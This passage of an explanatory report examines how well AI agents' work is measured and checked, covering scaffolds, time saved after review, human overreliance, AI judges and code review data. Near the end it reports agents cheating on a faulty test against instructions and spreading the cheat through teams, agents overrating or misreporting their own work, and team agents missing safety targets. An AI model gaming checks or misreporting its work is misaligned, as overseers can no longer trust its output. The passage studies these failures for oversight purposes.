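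Both numbers are correct, but the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one comes closer to showing the most a model can do. Customers get the higher performance only if their software has the same adaptations. The setup also affects scores on tasks other than puzzles. On a benchmark of 101 financial spreadsheet tasks that Snorkel AI hosts, GPT-6 Astra completes 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. In the Berkeley tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in the scaffold Cursor. However, Sun and colleagues calculate that among well-built scaffolds, changing the model shifts scores about three times as much as changing the scaffold.

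### How a score can be too low

Agents in a poor scaffold look worse than they are. When Mazeika and colleagues first ran GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index, it automated 1.7% of projects by typing commands, but only 0.8% when it could also operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, which it did badly. The setup was later improved, but it still runs on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard programs are unavailable, so the agents use free substitutes. Brand and Burnham suspect that models also score too low on APEX-Agents, because its scaffold makes them manage 79 special tools when they could probably do better by writing their own code.

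Small budgets have a similar effect. The Remote Labor Index originally allowed $30 per project, and by July it allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing time costs more. Higher limits might raise the scores further. But $150 is already three-quarters of what the median project cost when a person did it, so for many of these jobs a much bigger budget would show what an agent can do when it costs more than a person. Time limits seem to matter less, since only 3.8% of the Berkeley team's runs reached its five-hour limit.

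Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, so a low score isn't always due to a weak scaffold. The agent often improvised a script where an expert would have used specialised software. Better instructions might prevent these failures, but it isn't clear that more time or money would.

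All-or-nothing scoring understates how useful agents are to people who check their work. A floor plan with one wrong measurement fails, even if an architect could correct it in two minutes. So an agent with a 40% pass rate could still save its user a lot of work on most tasks. The strict score is appropriate when nobody will check the plan, because the builder would then use the wrong measurement.

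### What a test of unsupervised work would need

A company that wants to know whether it can stop reading an agent's output could borrow METR's method. It would give the agent real requests, as short and vague as its staff normally write them, along with the company's real files and the scaffold the agent will use on the job. People who need the results would decide whether to accept them. Some of the results should come from human colleagues, without the reviewers knowing which, because otherwise the company couldn't tell whether a 70% acceptance rate was due to bad work or strict reviewers.

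Acceptance isn't enough, because reviewers miss things. The company would also need to examine a random sample of the accepted work much more thoroughly, or track it for some months after people start using it and count the corrections. If reviewers accept 90% of results and a tenth of those are faulty, the agent's real success rate is 81%. The faulty 9% also give some idea of the damage agents would do without supervision, since they got past people who were looking for problems. It would also be worth rechecking a sample of the rejected work, in case the reviewers were too strict.

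The test should also record whether the agent reported its failures. Suppose one agent produces usable work 80% of the time, reports that it is stuck 18% of the time and delivers something wrong without a warning 2% of the time. Another produces usable work 90% of the time and delivers something wrong without a warning the other 10%. The second agent has the higher pass rate, but an owner who doesn't plan to check the work would usually be better off with the first, which needs more help but makes a fifth as many hidden errors.

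## How much output people must check, and how much time is left

*Net time saved* is the time AI saves minus the time a person spends instructing it, checking its work and fixing its errors. An agent that does four out of five tasks well may save its user hours or nothing, depending on how long the user takes to find the one it did badly.

### A model of one task

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand. Instructing an agent takes 5 minutes. If the result is bad, the person has to start again, so repair takes another 60. If the agent succeeds with probability p, using it saves time on average when

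instructing + checking + (1 − p) × repair < doing the task by hand

With 15 minutes of checking, this becomes 5 + 15 + 60(1 − p) < 60, so p must be above 1/3. With 45 minutes of checking, p must be above 5/6. The table gives the average minutes saved per task.

| Agent's success rate | 5-minute check | 15-minute check | 45-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| 80% | 38 | 28 | −2 |
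| 90% | 44 | 34 | 4 |
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The bottom row still includes checking time, because a user who doesn't know that the agent is perfect still has to check its work. Once an agent succeeds at most tasks, quicker checks can save more time than a higher success rate. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% saves 6 minutes a task, while cutting the check from 45 minutes to 15 saves 30.

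Repairing an agent's work can take less time than starting again. If the user can fix a typical error in 10 minutes, using the agent saves time at almost any success rate, even when checking takes 45 minutes. But repair can also take longer than the original task, for example if a programmer first has to understand a thousand lines of unfamiliar code. If each repair takes 90 minutes and each check takes 15, the agent has to succeed 56% of the time instead of 33%.

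The model counts only the person's minutes, assuming the person does something else while the agent runs. With a 90% success rate and a 15-minute check, each task takes 26 minutes of attention, so one person can complete 2.3 times as many tasks as by hand. A perfect agent would raise that to three times. Running more agents at once would not help further, because the person would have no time left to check their work. Catalini and colleagues make the same argument on a larger scale.

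### When skipping the check makes sense

A check turns an undetected error into a repair. It is therefore worth the difference between the two costs, multiplied by the chance of an error. Skipping it is rational when

(1 − p) × (cost of an undetected error − cost of repair) < cost of checking

This refines the simpler rule, which divided the time a check takes by the loss and ignored repairs. Suppose again that the agent succeeds 90% of the time and repair takes 60 minutes. With a 15-minute check, the user should skip it if an undetected error would waste less than 210 minutes of work. With a 45-minute check, that limit rises to eight and a half hours. So a programmer who approves a long change without reading it may be choosing sensibly, provided that an error would waste less than a day's work and that the programmer's own team would lose that time.

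Both formulas assume that checks catch every error. If a check catches only half of them, it is worth half as much, and the 210-minute limit becomes 360. A check that catches fewer errors is always a better candidate for skipping.

### Checking only the doubtful results

A person can check only the results most likely to be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much work this saves, using the *review burden*, which is the share of output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below a set limit. Ahuja set the limit at 1% of items.

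Ahuja, an independent researcher, chose six kinds of document work that regulated financial firms do every day:

- extracting fixed fields, such as fees, from fund documents
- screening names against a reference list
- reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions
- classifying clients under European financial rules
- summarising a long filing with sources
- comparing the terms of several funds

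Four models did each kind of work in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations, each run three times. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the citing set-up, it also had to quote a source passage and state its confidence for each item, and to decline if the document gave no answer. In the self-checking set-up, it did all this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it.

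Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed Ahuja's demonstration standard, which required getting one case completely right once. Only 32 passed the production standard, which required at least 99% of items to be right across all cases and runs, and identical output each time. It also required at least 95% of cited passages to exist in the source, and the stated confidence to separate right items from wrong ones.

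Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 were not accurate enough, which a single case had not revealed. The other three were accurate enough but gave different answers when run again. When asked whether a balance reconciled, one model was right about half the time, no better than guessing, so a demonstration with one balance could easily have succeeded. It gave the correct discrepancy far less often.

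To estimate how much output people must check, Ahuja split the cases in half and used the first half to choose a confidence cut-off. If a person checked every item below it, no more than 1% of all items would stay wrong. Ahuja then applied the cut-off to the second half, as a company would set one during a pilot and use it on new work. Choosing and testing the cut-off on the same cases would make it look better than it is, because it would be fitted to the errors in those cases.

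| Set-up | Items right | Review burden | Error limit held | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citing | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The method requires people to check 100% of plain tools' output almost by definition, because it relies on a confidence cut-off and these tools state no confidence. But with 3.8% of items wrong, checking a random 74% of them would reduce the remaining errors to 1% on average. All the tools also extracted fixed fields without error, so a firm could reasonably check that work much less. Confidence scores do seem to reduce checking, but probably by about a third rather than a half.

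The 44% for self-checking tools is doubtful as well. They missed the error limit most often, but by a margin of only one configuration, which could be chance. Ahuja also calculated the burden for a reviewer with perfect hindsight, which was 47% for self-checking tools. A real reviewer can't get below that without missing the limit, so the 44% probably comes from cut-offs that let too many errors through. If the 44% were sound, self-checking would be good value, since 10 more seconds of computing cost far less than a few minutes of a person's time.

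Halving the number of results people check saves the most time when each check is slow. In the one-task model with a 90% success rate, checking 49% of results instead of all of them raises the time saved from 34 minutes to about 42 with a 15-minute check, and from 4 minutes to about 27 with a 45-minute check, before accounting for missed errors. But confidence was least useful on one of the tasks that are slow to check, summarising real filings. The tools' confidence had a discrimination score of 0.52 on that task, barely better than guessing and close to the 0.54 of the most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker.

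These are early results from a single author, with four models and few cases. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which Ahuja generated from known values so that the correct answers would be certain. These documents are tidier than real ones, so the true review burden is probably higher. All 32 configurations that met the production standard did so on these four tasks, not on the two that used real filings. The output also consisted mostly of separate items that a person can check one by one. A large code change is harder to check this way, because an error in one file may be visible only from another.

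Even the answer key needed checking, because it classified one client as large although the client's figures fell below every threshold. Two models lost marks for classifying the client correctly, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Ahuja's automated verification missed the error, which was noticed only because a result looked implausible.

### How much checking agents' code gets

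The best public record of how much people check agents' work comes from programming. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, and anyone can see there who commented on a pull request, how it changed and when it was merged.

Most changes written by AI agents have no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in reasonably popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by AI agents, and 16% visibly involved a person. As in Amplifying's data, a person may have read some of the others without leaving a record.

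In the projects where Duma and colleagues also had human-written changes to compare, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones. In the remaining projects, the share for agents' changes was only about 10%, but some of those projects may review very little of anybody's code. So the low overall figure depends heavily on where people use agents, and doesn't necessarily mean that developers are careless with them.

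The share of merged agent changes that no human reviewed may also be falling. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that it dropped from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human changes. But they also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Both could be true if more projects now require a review but each reviewer looks less carefully.

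Estimates of how much review agents' changes get depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' changes, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Such differences in counting may explain why Amplifying found no recorded human reviewer on 44.3% of merged agent changes, three times the share that Agarwal and colleagues found.

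Some AI developers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Fewer comments per line could mean that the code has improved, but there is also a limit to how many lines a person can read in a day.

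### Why agents' code can merge faster and still need more review

Agents' code changes merge several times faster than human ones, according to Agarwal and colleagues. But Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that people exchange 11.8% more comments when they review agents' code than when they review human code (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 2026). Their data cover 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025, but a person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of them.

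The 11.8% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1.76 to about 1.97 comments per conversation, and the agents wrote some of the extra comments themselves. But the discussions were also less productive. When people reviewed agents' code, 17.5% of conversations led to a related change without further exchanges, compared with 47.6% when they reviewed human-written code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't.

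The two findings are compatible because they describe different sets of changes. Zhong and colleagues counted comments only on changes that had a review conversation, whereas the average time to merge includes changes that nobody discussed. Suppose that 80 of 100 agent changes merge within ten minutes without discussion, the other 20 are discussed and take three days, and every human change takes one day. The typical agent change then merges far sooner than the typical human one, although the agent changes that people discuss take three times as long.

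Real data show a similar split. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent changes by hand. In 79.1%, they saw no reviewer ask for revisions or edit the work directly. In 15.4%, a reviewer did at least one of these, and the remaining 5.5% were unclear. Reviewers stepped in this way on 59% of changes by GitHub's Copilot, 23% by Devin and under 1% by OpenAI's Codex. Peralta and colleagues think the differences between agents reflect the projects that use each one as well as the agents themselves.

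Changes can also merge quickly because they are easy. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that developers of popular Python projects gave agents mostly repetitive, well-defined tasks. They compared 2,275 merged agent changes with the same number of human ones, and the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs. A brief look is enough when errors are rare and do little harm. However, the comparison covers only merged changes, so reviewers had already rejected some of the bad ones.

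A third reason is that time to merge measures how long a change waits, rather than how long people work on it. A human-written change may wait two days for a colleague who then reads it in ten minutes. A developer who uses an agent may spend an hour correcting its work before the pull request exists, and can then merge it immediately. These studies count comments and delays but didn't time the reviewers, so they don't provide a checking time to use in the one-task model.

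Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, in which 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. For AI-written code, more of them also wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves instead of relying on tests, which takes longer. Reviewers may be less strict in practice, when they have a queue of pull requests to review, and those who answer surveys about code review may be unusually conscientious.

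The person who saves time is often not the person who checks the work. A contributor who spends 5 minutes instructing an agent and submits the result unread saves 55 minutes on an hour's work, even if a volunteer then spends 45 minutes finding out that it doesn't work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report that reviewers are willing to look at AI-written changes if they are small, come with a reason and some evidence that they work, and have a person who takes responsibility for them. Otherwise, the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Projects have begun to protect their reviewers. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects in which 118 had rules about AI, and about three-quarters of those rules required human involvement.

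### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial can compare the total time tasks take with and without AI. That total includes instructing the AI, checking its work and repairing it, so the steps don't have to be timed separately. METR ran the first such trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, 16 developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

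The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so AI very probably slowed the developers down. But on average they thought it had cut their time by roughly a fifth, which was too favourable by about 40 percentage points. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 48.

These developers were a hard test for AI because people who know a project well work fast by hand, which leaves little time to save, and have high standards for what they will merge. In the one-task model, a developer who can do a task by hand in 30 minutes saves no time by using an agent that takes 5 minutes to instruct and 25 minutes to check, even if the agent never fails.

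METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the trial's results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
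| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) still thinks it likely that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial underestimates the saving because it was missing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. To take part, developers had to agree to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more of them refused than before. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

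METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from doing slow work by hand. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken.

TFD (2026, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*) tried to estimate how much time saving this selection could hide. In METR's published data, AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases observed. This gave an overall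 saving of about 20%.

TFD offers this only as a rough calculation, and it can't represent tasks more extreme than any in the trial, such as a 20-hour job that takes 2 hours with AI. But it suggests that selection would have to be severe to turn METR's results into a doubling of speed. The 12% figure is another sign that developers expect too much, since they had predicted large savings on these tasks.

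METR has since tested a design in which everyone gets AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR assigned them at random to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

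That is a big difference between models released only months apart, so today's agents probably save more time than was measured in 2025. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves over working by hand. The task also suits agents well, because a program's running time is easy to measure. A new model might save much less on work that takes an expert an hour to judge.

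*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, lists other studies of coding assistants. Some found large time savings, others found no significant savings, and others found slower work. Their results are hard to combine into one estimate because some studies measured time per task, some counted code changes, and some asked developers how productive they felt.

### What people report about their own time

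Self-reported time savings are much larger than those in METR's trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

A speedup can overstate the value of using AI. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but they wouldn't have built it by hand. In the one-task model, the time a task takes by hand counts as saved only if somebody would have spent it.

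METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Records of AI use can also overstate how much time it saves. METR (2026) estimated from seven staff members' Claude Code sessions in January 2026 that they had finished the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people choose to use AI for the tasks where it helps most.

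A large saving on some tasks also becomes smaller across a whole job. Kwa uses the formula

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how much faster coding has become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work (0 means fixed proportions). U is the resulting increase in the person's total output. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time and is now 2.3 times as fast, as in the one-task model with a 90% success rate and a 15-minute check. The researcher's output then rises by a factor of 1.4 if σ is 0, and by about 1.5 if σ is close to 1.

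In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers, 67 respondents described how they had lost time when using coding agents. About half (49%) mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned checking, which for some took more time than the agent had saved. Yet the engineers who complained about poor output reported the same median saving as the others, nine hours a week. They may have already subtracted the wasted time, or they may remember successes better than failures. The question also didn't cover time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so a team's total saving could be smaller than the sum of its members' answers.

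In the best-known estimate, the software company Workday (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is spent correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. The figure comes from a November 2025 survey of 3,200 full-time employees who use AI at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of these, 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. At the reported rate, someone who saves five hours before rework keeps about three.

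An average of 40% is plausible. In the one-task model with a 90% success rate and a 15-minute check, checking and repair take 21 of the 55 minutes left after instructing the agent, or 38%. With a 45-minute check they take 93%, so the average could combine easy tasks on which people lose almost none of that time with hard ones on which they lose nearly all of it.

Only 14% of employees in Workday's survey said they consistently got a clear benefit from AI after rework. But nobody timed the respondents, and Workday has an interest in the result, because it blames the rework on "one-size-fits-all AI tools" and sells its own AI as the alternative. A company can measure its own figure by timing a few dozen real tasks, choosing at random which ones are done with AI. Asking its staff would be easier, but the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

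## Whether people or other AI systems can do the checking

The estimates of time saved assumed that a check finds every error. Human reviewers miss many errors, and they may miss more as agents improve, because errors become rarer and reviewers get less practice doing the work themselves. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has other weaknesses.

### Why human reviewers miss errors

If an agent gets 99 results in 100 right and a reviewer reads 20 a day, the reviewer will come across about one error a week. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time, and may not learn about the errors until they do damage.

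*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem. Simulated people solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they check, and otherwise get a vaguer, overly favourable impression. So a person who stops checking no longer gets the evidence that might make them start again. This is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding, but it fits any job where errors take months to surface.

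In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission, so users get into the habit of clicking "approve". They also do less of the work themselves and lose the expertise they would need to notice an unusual mistake, which beginners may never acquire. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

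Mitchell and colleagues support this mostly with research on chatbots and older kinds of automation. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that users only have to judge the page a search engine returns, but have to follow an agent's series of actions as they happen. That makes checking harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Testing the same reviewers repeatedly over a year would help settle the question.

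*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people accept wrong answers from AI. It used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, only about 31% of their answers were right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Across 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to figures quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

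The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a later experiment on questions the AI model usually got wrong. People got 27% right without AI and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with AI to only 16%.

Someone reviewing an agent's work for a client may take more care than people who answer puzzles online, who have little at stake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies closer to that situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but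 none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers to research questions, using three different summaries of what the agent had done. They recognised 39% to 65% of the wrong answers as wrong, depending on the summary. That works out to 36 correct judgements out of 69, or about half, although participants typically spent five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. Those who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The agent ran on GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer agents make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

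### What helps people check

People check more when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, so they could check a suggestion by seeing whether the line crossed a wall.

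In small and medium mazes, a line showing the AI's route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve by hand, people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits. They also accepted fewer when routes were easier to check than a written list such as "left, up, right", and when correct answers earned higher pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, so careless acceptance is partly a choice that better tools can change.

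However, faster checking isn't always more accurate. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy account of an agent's steps doesn't prove that the agent overlooked a better source, in the way that a line through a wall proves that a route is wrong.

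Drawing reviewers' attention to assumptions may still help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts using different prompts. Those with prompts about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those with "what if" prompts missed the most. Reviewers don't always start with the parts most likely to be wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI tool had done and examined the data only once something looked off. They could easily miss a wrong result if the method was sensible.

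Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and separate the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from approval. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output, which gives reviewers something to find and measures how well they are doing. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, along with six real ones. If the reviewer catches about 75% of all errors, there were probably about eight real ones, and two got through. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

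### AI judges

The most informative test of an AI judge comes from the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to act as the judge. It opened the AI's files and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge on four earlier models, setting its threshold so that it accepted about as much of their work as people had (3.3%), and then applied it to two newer models.

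| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

At these rates, the judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables on 240 projects, and people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 that the judge accepted, or 65%, even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted. For Opus 4.8, people rejected at least 56% of the deliverables the judge accepted, so a client who relied on this judge would mostly be paying for unacceptable work from either model.

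The judge was much better at ranking models. Its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means the two orders are identical. So a developer could use it to see whether a new model is an improvement, at least if the difference is large. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, but the judge accepted only 5% more.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the overestimate to the judge lacking some of the skills that judging requires. Some faults, like GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture, show up only in professional software. Operating such software is one of the things agents do worst, so the judge had the same weakness. This probably mattered less for the earlier models, whose work often had faults that anyone could see.

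Judging text and office files takes less of this skill, and AI judges come closer to human judges on these tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval, the automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, but OpenAI still doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

An imperfect judge can also improve work before anyone sees it. Agents tend to overrate their own work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports a test in which one model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. To counter this tendency, agents in the July tests on the Remote Labor Index had to revise each draft until a critic approved it or the budget ran out. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the client's brief. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

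The critic can approve bad work. Suppose 30% of a worker's drafts are good, and the critic approves all of those and a fifth of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it approves 30 good ones and 14 bad ones, so 68% of the approved drafts are good, up from 30% of all drafts. Further rounds won't raise that share if the critic keeps missing the same faults. The center chose budgets that few projects would exhaust, so the critic probably approved most of Claude Fable 5's deliverables, but people rejected 84% of them.

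An AI reviewer can be more useful alongside a human reviewer than in place of one. A person and an AI system that each catch half of all errors will together catch three-quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same errors. Anthropic found that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs its engineers had missed, which suggests that the misses overlap only partly. The benefit shrinks if the person reads less carefully because an AI system has already approved the work.

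### When agents check one another

Many companies now run agents in teams, where one agent builds on another's work. Two studies from November 2026 found that working in teams can make mistakes more likely, although having more agents could also mean more chances to notice them.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not meet both targets on this data, so the agents had to compromise. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

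With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's record on one task was a poor guide to how a team of its copies would do on another.

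On the sepsis task, agents in teams mostly kept to the part the manager had given them. Teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but for much less of it on the recommender task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, helped more, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across both tasks.

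Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less. The gap therefore reflects different priorities as well as missed problems. Still, an owner would want to know that dividing a job among agents can change which goal they sacrifice.

The other study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. They could obey and fail the test, report it as faulty, or cheat. Of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

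In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It did far better than the freelance judge, probably because the question was narrow and the answer was visible in the code. The reviewer could keep bad code out of the product, but seeing the rejected code still gave other agents the idea of cheating. Of 172 agents, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

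Owners can reduce the spread of cheating by controlling what agents see. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. Starting the next problem with a fresh agent that had only its predecessor's notes also helped. These agents cheated in 39% of cases, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

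Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass every test, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, an agent that has read its teammates' work can't give an independent second opinion on it.

### Formal proof

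Automated checking works best when the checker needs none of the skill that went into the work. The clearest example is the formal proof in mathematics, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Such a proof usually has far too many steps for a person to check, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that mathematicians generally leave the checking to software. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, and this check requires no understanding of why the steps were chosen.

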